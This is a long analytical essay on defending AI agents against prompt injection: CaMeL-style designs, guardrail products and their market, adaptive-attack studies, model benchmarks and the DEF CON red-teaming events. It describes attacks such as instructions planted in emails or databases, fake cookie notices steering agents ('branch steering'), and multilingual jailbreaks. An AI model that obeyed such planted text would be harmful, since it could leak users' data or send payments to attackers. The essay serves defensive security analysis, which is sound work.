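Defenders of the old approach can also point to other flaws that nobody can patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and can leak secrets in the process. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic, has no built-in way to check that the information is true. The industry copes with both by fixing specific exploits where it can, making attacks harder and adding other layers of protection.

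These examples show that unpatchable flaws aren't unique to AI, but the causes differ. BGP persists because it is too entrenched to replace, whereas nobody knows how to build a replacement for LLMs.

The comparison with gullible employees works up to a point. Companies often require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it, so that a swindler has to deceive both. Two LLMs that read the same malicious text offer less protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers optimised one attack for the main model and another for the model guarding it, and got past both. Separation of duties works better if the part of the system that can act never reads the attacker's text.

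### Taking power away from the model

The NCSC post recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger send mail from its chief executive's account, so an LLM that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to do so either.

This rule doesn't depend on whether the email looks malicious, but it prevents a lot of useful work. Suppose an executive asks an assistant to read the day's email and forward anything operational to the chief of staff. Under the rule, the assistant couldn't forward anything once it had opened a message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that Willison (2025) discusses, proposes designs that make a similar trade-off by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary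 tasks.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) had suggested a way to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. A "privileged" model takes the owner's request and controls the tools, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never sees that text. For example, it can tell the system to display an email summary without reading the summary itself.

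Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The quarantined model could still return false information, such as an attacker's address in place of a client's, and the privileged model would use it without looking. Their own system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the owner's last email and send him a reminder about the next day's meeting. The privileged model, which sees only this request, writes a program along these lines:

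```python
message = fetch_latest_email()
bob = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=bob, text="Reminder: we are meeting tomorrow")
```

CaMeL then runs the program as follows:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an LLM, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
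3. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email. If the owner's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the owner for approval.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward all the owner's correspondence to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the program has no line that forwards anything. The quarantined model might return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, but the interpreter would ask the owner before sending the reminder there.

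CaMeL therefore protects an agent roughly as a parameterised query protects a database, by fixing the structure of the task before the attacker's text arrives. The LLM that reads the email is still as easy to fool as before. But the tags, a version of Hardy's capabilities, are checked by ordinary code, so the attacker's text can't override its rules.

Schulhoff, who argued that nobody can "patch a brain", also published an account of CaMeL's weaknesses. On 10 February 2026 Schulhoff withdrew that account, saying that it mischaracterised the original system and that the attack it described doesn't work against CaMeL. The old text is still online below the correction, so readers could easily repeat the mistake.

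### What CaMeL costs

The main drawback is that the privileged model has to plan the whole task before any data is read. If a file refers to a second file, a person will simply open it, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allowed for it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents worked together. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that it may shrink as models get better at planning.

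They ran CaMeL without any rules about where data could go, and it completes fewer tasks when such rules are added. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks and attacks. Without the rules, CaMeL completed 67% of ordinary tasks with one model and 71% with another. With the rules, it completed 37.5% with either model. These percentages are rough because the test had only 16 different tasks, each run three times.

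The same experiment suggests that separating the two models provides most of the protection. Only five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the rules switched off, and none of 588 did with them on. A company might reasonably decide that blocking the last few attacks isn't worth losing almost half of the completed tasks. That would be risky for a bank, though, because a real attacker would concentrate on the attacks that still worked.

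*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another test, in which an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59. Developers of competing systems ran both this test and the banking test, and they had to adapt or rerun CaMeL themselves, so the results may understate how well CaMeL performs.

With CaMeL, someone also has to write and update the rules, and the owner has to approve exceptions. Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start saying yes to everything.

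### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL can't help much when the owner asks the agent to do whatever a document says. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a bill and pay it, and the attacker replaces the bill with a different one. Garby and colleagues built a system to track data more rigorously than CaMeL does, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks used this sort of substitution. The system could have blocked them by refusing to make payments based on the contents of files, but then it couldn't have paid the genuine bill either.

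An attacker can also influence which part of the plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since the privileged model can't see the screen, it has to write a long plan with branches for many possible situations, such as a website showing a cookie notice. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that the agent follows its plan for closing cookie notices and clicks on the advertisement. The paper calls this "branch steering". CaMeL's separation of planning from reading doesn't prevent it, because every click was in the plan. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the protection.

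CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents delegate tasks to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database telling the system to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the request because it came from its "user". The messaging agent sent the summary to both the coworker and the attacker.

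Their remedy resembles a parameterised query. An agent must send instructions and outside data to another agent separately, and the interpreter will not run a request that mixes them. In their tests on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL alone, and zero with this remedy added.

Some gaps are mistakes in the software, not limits of the design. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss information that leaks when a program skips a step. For example, a program might initially mark a customer as rich and change the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the mark, so CaMeL doesn't tag it as secret. But the unchanged mark reveals that the balance is high, and an attacker could get the program to send the mark out. Researchers described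 this kind of leak in the 1970s.

*INFUSE* (2026) found that a control based on CaMeL's principles did not measurably reduce successful attacks on agents that type commands directly into a computer's command line. The paper tested a simplified version, though, and states that the result doesn't apply to every form of CaMeL.

### Later designs and adoption

Several projects in 2026 tried to make this approach more reliable or more efficient. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent takes any action. In the paper's example, a security team's policy requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each action just before the agent takes it, so the agent might do a lot of work before CaMeL detects that the plan has no approval step. CaMeLoT detects the omission at the start and prompts the privileged model to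 correct the plan.

Garby and colleagues' system lets the privileged model declare in advance that the program may trust a particular piece of outside data. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. This flexibility also let the two successful attacks through.

Other defences work outside the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that runs at the operating-system level. An attacker can word an instruction in countless ways, but to carry it out the agent still has to start a program or open a network connection through the operating system. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Schneier, Brodt and colleagues likewise argue that prompt injection is only the first step of an attack and that defenders can interrupt the later ones.

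Microsoft provides the clearest sign of adoption. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced FIDES, a system that labels data by whether it is trustworthy and whether it is confidential. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the privileged model plan one step at a time while hiding untrusted data from it. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). It has also built prototypes, described in *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, that apply such controls to its GitHub Copilot coding assistant.

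These controls are probably still uncommon. According to Microsoft's announcement, most agents in use rely on either a warning in their instructions or a homemade list of permitted actions. Microsoft has an interest in making these alternatives look poor. An old-fashioned list can work reasonably well if somebody keeps it short, though Claude Code's list failed because it included one command too many.

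### Which part is new

Prompt injection is new in its cause. SQL injection confused data with commands, and the Tymshare compiler confused its own permissions with its user's. In both cases, engineers could find where the confusion happened and separate the two there. Nobody has found a place inside an LLM where instructions can be separated from data, and a strict separation would also make agents less useful. Prompt injection is therefore not just a matter of checking inputs.

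The methods for containing prompt injection are mostly familiar. CaMeL combines capabilities with data-flow tracking, which security researchers have studied since the 1970s, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities to today's agent developers. An experienced security engineer already knows why an email assistant shouldn't have access to payroll. Choosing permissions for a program whose job changes with every request is harder and remains a research problem.

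Developers can still influence how much harm prompt injection does. As Sinha and colleagues point out, the industry isn't yet locked into insecure designs for AI systems the way the internet is locked into BGP. David C is more worried because of what happened with SQL injection. It was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made the attack rare only after about another decade of breaches.

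## Guardrail products and the tests that broke them

Designs like CaMeL take a lot of work and stop agents from doing some useful things, so many companies would rather buy a product that filters out attacks. These products attract the strongest accusations of hype. Critics are mostly right about what the filters can do against a determined attacker, but their criticism applies to a smaller part of the market than Schulhoff's title suggests.

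### What the vendors sell

Schulhoff says most of the industry sells automated red teaming and guardrails. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker, and the automated version usually has one LLM write and refine attacks on another. A guardrail is a filter, usually also a model, that reads an LLM's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Vendors offer guardrails against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

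Schulhoff gives an account, which he calls somewhat speculative, of how vendors use red-teaming tools to sell guardrails. A company's security chief hears that prompt injection is a big problem and calls a vendor. The vendor runs its red-teaming tool on the company's chatbot and gets it to write hate speech and give customers bad advice. The alarmed security chief asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack.

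This test always finds something. Schulhoff counts more than 2,000 automated red-teaming systems and says pretty much all of them work against any model. Because every model fails, a buyer can't learn from the test whether their system is worse than anyone else's, or whether the failure matters. If a chatbot has no tools and no access to private data, an attacker gains little by making it write hate speech, which other models will also produce. A screenshot might still embarrass the company, but Schulhoff thinks the company can do little about that.

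He does recommend red teaming the places where a model connects to ordinary software. A tester might find that the model can read files it doesn't need, or that its code runs outside a sandbox, and the company can fix both.

The main difficulty in testing guardrails, which Willison raised, is that attackers look for the prompts that get through. A filter's score on a sample of old attacks is a poor guide to how long that search will take. Schulhoff's case against guardrails starts from the number of possible prompts, which he puts at 1 followed by a million zeros. Nobody could test a filter on all of them, but this is a weak argument on its own. A random sample of attacks would give a good estimate of the share that a filter stops, just as pollsters can estimate a vote without interviewing every voter.

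### Where the money goes

Around the start of 2026, Schulhoff predicted a market correction once companies realised what guardrails couldn't do. Spending has kept growing since. Gartner (2026) puts the market for securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% in a year, and forecasts $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Tarre (2026), in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*, explains that Gartner's figures cover tools that protect AI and exclude security products that only use it. That is probably one reason they are so much smaller than the $142 billion projection on IBM's page.

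Gartner's forecasts deserve some caution after its 2020 prediction that attacks on machine learning would soon be common, but its breakdown of the 2026 figure is still useful:

| Segment | Spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million |
| AI usage control | $433 million |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million |
| AI gateways | $251 million |
| Other | $1,368 million |

Guardrails presumably fall mainly under application security, although gateways, which sit between a company's software and the models it uses, can also include them. Schulhoff considers tools for governance, compliance and observability (recording what an AI system does) "very important and useful". A reader could therefore accept his whole argument about guardrails and still approve of a good part of this spending. The size of that part is unclear because nearly half the total is categorized as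 "other".

Large security companies have bought many of the start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases made over 18 months in 2024 and 2025:

| Buyer | Start-up | Reported or estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
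| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million |

Acquisitions continued in 2026. In May, Akamai agreed to pay roughly $205 million for LayerX, an AI and browser security company, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) reported that Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August. Investors also kept funding independent companies such as HiddenLayer, which raised $100 million in September, according to Arghire's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (2026).

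CrowdStrike then bought two companies on the same day, one for each half of Schulhoff's sales cycle. According to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, Dreadnode runs simulated attacks on AI agents using more than 100 techniques. Fiddler, which accounts for about four-fifths of the combined price, sells models that filter malicious prompts and harmful output, and tools for tracing which step of an agent's work went wrong.

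These prices aren't good evidence that the products work. Forrester says the buyers wanted skilled staff, a quick route to market and, above all, to avoid "being the only major player without an AI security story". Investors didn't wait for proof at the start of the boom either. Venture in Security's *It's complicated*, written a little over a year after ChatGPT came out, described companies with an early product and no material revenue raising $50 million to $100 million.

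In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole said that standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time". He expects gateways and the model developers' own guardrails to absorb it. Care would bet on products that decide, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf. Such products are closer to the access controls that security engineers recommend for agents than to filters for suspicious text. However, moving a filter into a larger product does not in itself improve the filter, and customers may find it harder to test once it is bundled with their firewall.

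### Twelve defences and 500 attackers

The main evidence against guardrails comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three added wording to the prompt, three trained the model to resist known attacks, four were separate filters, and two relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about.

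The researchers used adaptive attacks, as people studying adversarial examples had learned to do years earlier. For most of the defences, a program proposed an attack and used the defended system's response to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran a contest in which over 500 people attacked defended agents by hand for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The adaptive attack raised this to 96%. In the contest, people beat every challenge.

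The results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, show what several defences added to an ordinary system. The third column gives the success rate of a standard attack from AgentDojo. The fourth gives the share of scenarios in which the adaptive program found a working attack within 800 tries, and the last gives the median number of tries its successes took.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries |
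|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both interfered little with ordinary work but did little to stop the adaptive attack. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's real request. If the model still takes the same action, MELON treats that as a sign of injection.

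The other four are filters. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but it blocked so much harmless text that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by almost half. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work but stopped almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that tuning the filters to an acceptable rate of false alarms might remove even the modest protection some of them offer.

### Why fixed tests mislead

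Developers usually test a guardrail by running a fixed list of known attacks through it and counting how many it stops. The people who wrote those attacks had never seen the guardrail and were trying to fool another system, often an older model. The developers may also have used similar attacks to build the guardrail. In that case, a high score shows that it recognises attacks like the ones it learned from, but a real attacker can try something else.

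Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show how misleading a fixed test can be. With no added defence, the standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against the model, but the adaptive attack worked in 75% of scenarios. A vendor could have added a guardrail that did nothing, run the standard test and truthfully reported that no attacks got through. To judge a guardrail by a fixed test, the buyer needs to know how the same model does without it.

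The paper is limited evidence against commercial products. Only one of the four filters, Google's Model Armor, was proprietary. The Protect AI detector was a 2024 model built from a small, older type of language model, and may not be what Palo Alto Networks has sold since buying the company. The paper didn't test products from Lakera, CalypsoAI or most of the other start-ups that larger companies bought. Their filters might do better, although a vendor who believes this can easily arrange an adaptive test and publish the result.

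The researchers also gave the attackers a lot of help. The attack program received each filter's confidence score, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. An outsider emailing somebody's AI assistant would usually see neither. Nasr and colleagues gave this help because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, but a buyer should care about the effort.

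Schulhoff was one of the paper's main contributors and helped run the contest, so the paper isn't independent support for his argument. But several of the researchers work for Google DeepMind and reported that Google's own filter failed.

### What a 99% filter stops

Suppose that a filter stops 99% of attempts, and that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

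1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance falls to 5% if the system locks the attacker out after five attempts, and rises to 99.97% with the 800 tries that Nasr and colleagues allowed. A vendor could therefore say that the filter stops 99% of attacks while a researcher says that it almost always fails, and both could be right, because the vendor is counting attempts and the researcher is counting scenarios in which any attempt worked.

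The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some scenarios were probably much easier to attack than others, so attacks on the easy ones succeeded early and further attempts at the hard ones achieved little.

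Assuming that attempts are independent can also make a filter look too strong, because attackers learn from their failures. Against one of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues' attack program failed at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a successful attack. If the 99% figure came from testing against a fixed list of old attacks, it might not apply to such an attacker.

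The lockout changes the calculation a lot, but only if the company notices failed attempts and knows that they came from the same person. An attacker who can open new accounts gets five more tries with each one. Somebody attacking email assistants may not need a second try. If they send one malicious email to each of 10,000 people and the filter stops 99% of them, about 100 still get through. An attacker can also buy the product and practise on it in private.

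Lockouts also catch innocent people. If a filter wrongly flags one in 200 harmless messages, someone who sends 1,000 will have about five flagged, which would be enough to lock them out. A company could raise the limit, but then attackers would get more attempts.

### What guardrails are still good for

Defenders of guardrails can reply that making attacks harder is worth something. The Gemini results offer some support, since PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46. That is a small obstacle for a program, though it might discourage a person working by hand. Schulhoff disagrees, because the people in his contests were not put off by guardrails that took a bit longer to beat. But contestants are playing for prize money and have no fear of arrest, while a criminal can give up and attack somebody else.

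The phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied mostly relied on crude tricks. If people who attack AI agents are similar, a mediocre filter could stop a fair number of them. Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters useful but limited, and say they can block unsophisticated attacks.

Filters can also be useful when there is no attacker. An employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot isn't trying to get around the filter, so its weakness against adaptive attacks doesn't matter. Schulhoff allows that narrow guardrails may have some use, such as stopping a company's chatbot from discussing competitors. But vendors shouldn't present success at these tasks as evidence that filters stop attackers.

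A filter also produces a record of what it blocked. David C of the NCSC says attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a company that watches for failed attempts to use an agent's tools might detect them early. He recommends that companies consider logging a model's full inputs and outputs. A lockout needs this kind of signal, so a filter might be more useful for detecting attacks than for blocking them, provided that somebody responds to the alerts.

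David C's advice on products is more moderate than Schulhoff's. He tells organisations to beware of anything that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to favour vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. He also wants designers to put more effort into limits enforced by ordinary code than into blocking malicious text.

Some marketing fails this test. CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025) says Lakera offers capabilities for "preventing unintended actions" that result from prompt attacks, but gives no success rate. Check Point's chief executive promised a full "end-to-end" AI security stack after the company bought Lakera. Gartner is more careful. Its analyst Shailendra Upadhyay expects customers to gain confidence as these defences "become more reliable", which suggests they aren't reliable enough yet.

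Some vendors have started to sell more than filters. Fiddler's chief executive, Krishna Gade, talks about helping companies understand what their agents did and intervene when an agent goes wrong. CrowdStrike announced its acquisitions along with a "kill switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. A kill switch doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, so attackers can't get past it by rewording an attack. But an administrator has to notice the problem first, and by then the agent might already have leaked data.

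### How well the newest models resist

A company's choice of model can matter more than its choice of filter. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the adaptive attack better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any filter except PIGuard. GPT-5 Mini also completed far more ordinary tasks than Gemini did with PIGuard.

Models have improved since then. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested 22 models in late 2026 on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, into which it had inserted attacks based on ones that its researchers had found in the real world. Some of the results were:

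| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% |

The margins of error are two to five percentage points for the top six models, so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It does show that choosing a model carelessly can have serious consequences.

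PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks, so it has a reason to make models look vulnerable. But the attacks seem to be a prepared set, in which case an attacker who adapted to one model would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5, yet a third of PromptArmor's succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family. The results probably differ because PromptArmor designed newer attacks for longer tasks, while Peters-Gill and colleagues used an existing set. OpenAI is unlikely to have made its models that much worse between versions.

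Developers also publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security firm. Anthropic wants to sell the model and Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject, but an outside benchmark is still more convincing than a test a developer designs for itself.

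An earlier Anthropic system card is more informative because it breaks the results down. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards helped, but the type of task mattered much more, so the coding result alone would give a very misleading picture of the model's safety.

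Developers' own filters can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this sometimes happens with Fable 5's safeguards, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. These safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing the model for things like hacking, not to protect them from prompt injection, but any filter faces the same trade-off between catching attacks and letting harmless requests through. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms but said that the filters would continue to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic can send a blocked request to a less capable model, so the customer still gets an answer, but a company whose guardrail blocks an invoice may need someone to handle it.

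### What a buyer should ask

A demonstration in which the vendor breaks the customer's chatbot answers almost none of the questions that matter. Better ones include:

- **What could an attacker make our system do?** The buyer can answer this before calling a vendor, by listing the data the system can read and the actions it can take. If it can only chat about public information, there may be nothing to buy. If it can send money or private data, the first job is to remove any access it doesn't need.
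- **Who tried to break the product, and how hard did they try?** The best evidence is a report by outside testers who knew how the product worked and could adapt their attacks to it. The report should give success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts, and say how many attempts the testers made in total. If a filter lets 1% of independent attempts through, a tester who makes 300 of them still has about a 5% chance of seeing none succeed.
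- **What does it add to the model we already have?** The vendor should run the same attacks with the product switched off. This also helps a buyer decide whether to spend the money on a more resistant model.
- **How much ordinary work does it block?** A trial on the buyer's own tasks would show this, and would also show how much delay the filter adds. It should cover every language that customers use, since people in the industry told Schulhoff that many products rely heavily on their performance in English.
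- **What happens when it blocks an attack, and when it misses one?** The Software Strategies Blog suggests asking to see the product block an agent's attempt to use a tool, together with the log entry that the security team would see. The buyer could then ask the vendor to assume that the filter has failed, and to show which limits outside the model would still prevent a payment or a data leak.
- **Will we still need it next year?** Forrester advises customers to ask which features of an acquired product are available now, and whether the new owner will bundle them or sell them separately. A company that already pays for a large security platform may be about to get a similar filter as part of it, and could reasonably sign a short contract or wait.

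## The public AI red-teaming exercises at DEF CON

A company that wants outsiders to attack its AI model can hire testers or invite the public. The best-known public exercises are the Generative Red Team events at DEF CON, a hacker conference held every August in Las Vegas. The AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists who run AI events there, helped organise one in 2023 and another in 2024. Its founder, Sven Cattell, came to believe that most AI red teaming missed the point, and the editors of the conference's own report made the same criticism in ruder terms.

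### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

In 2023 the organisers wanted as many people as possible to take part. According to their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part and sent 164,208 messages, slightly below the message count in the title. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could.

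In most of the challenges, participants tried to make a model make arithmetic mistakes, describe an ocean that doesn't exist, or say that some groups of people matter less than others. These tasks had little to do with breaking into systems. One challenge in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, was closer to a real attack. The model played a systems administrator, and the participant had to get it to add them to the "Administrators" group. The rules banned prompt injection, though a real attacker would ignore such a rule. Judges awarded points for successful attempts, and the top three scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

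The organisers' later analysis, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that the most successful tricks looked much like ordinary use. People asked the model to play a role or write a story, or they claimed to be experts and the model agreed with them. A user could therefore steer a model into a wrong answer by accident. This finding is useful, but it is mostly about safety rather than security, since such accidents involve no attacker.

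Nobody could use the results to rank the models fairly, because the transcripts didn't show which company's model had produced each answer. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. The organisers later conceded in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws".

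### Attacking the model card

In 2024 the AI Village set a harder task with a single target: OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with its guardrail model, WildGuard. Participants received OLMo's model card, which described what the model was for and how well it performed. To win money, they had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted the card. The organisers had made the card's claims "intentionally lofty and unachievable" (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024), which left many contradictions to find.

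Judges from the Allen Institute and its partner in safety testing, UL Research Institutes, spent two days in the room assessing whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and violated the card. In all, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the conference's report for policymakers, puts the bounties at $7,850, shared among 48 people. McGregor and colleagues, who ran the judging, give the total as $7,400, and neither account explains the difference.

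Most participants started by looking for one input that worked, as hackers normally do. The judges sent most of these reports back. During the first day, they introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 bounty for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 bounty, so the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks by the end of the day. One security engineer, annoyed by both the original standard and the later change, kept going and earned $2,350, about 30% of the total paid.

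Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, won the prize for best single submission. His first bounty was for a jailbreak that switched between languages. He then read the card more closely and noticed that it did not cover legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarise laws he had made up, including a Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill", and OLMo gave a bill number and a description. He had eight prompts that worked, but the judges wanted 20, so he invented more laws.

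The Allen Institute responded by adding a warning to the model card that OLMo might give professional advice and shouldn't replace a qualified person. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who had filed invented cases in court. They offer no evidence for this, and it seems optimistic, because OLMo was still just as likely to invent laws and a lawyer who doesn't check a citation may not read a model card.

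The exercise also uncovered an ordinary engineering mistake. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software was supposed to return a refusal. Instead, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and nobody could have found the mistake by testing either model alone.

### Why the chapter says "bullshit"

The Almanack's AI chapter is headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Adam Shostack, a security consultant who wrote the introduction, admits that hackers enjoy shocking language but says they expect facts to back it up. The editors complain that policymakers keep hearing that red teaming will secure AI, while "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure." They want developers to decide what a system should and shouldn't do, then design and test it accordingly, with red teaming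 as one of the tests.

In 2023 CyberScoop described AI red teaming as "essentially undefined". CSET (2024) reported that people at that year's conference mostly used the term to mean prompting a language model, although security professionals still associated it with breaking into networks. A developer can therefore tell a government that it has red-teamed a model even if nobody has attacked the software around the model.

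The chapter has no data on whether red-teamed systems are safer than others, so its case depends mostly on an included essay by Cattell with a much milder title, "We Need to Integrate and Unify for Security". Cattell begins with documentation, because a tester can't say whether an answer is a flaw unless someone has stated what the model is for. Violent text might be a failure in a homework helper but what a novelist wanted. Model cards should state this purpose, but Cattell says most don't.

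Evaluations are sets of prompts with code to check the answers. Developers write them to test for problems they already know about. Cattell says that much of what developers call red teaming is just running these evaluations and reporting the scores. Even the largest company can't write enough evaluations to cover everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so somebody has to look for the problems that nobody thought of.

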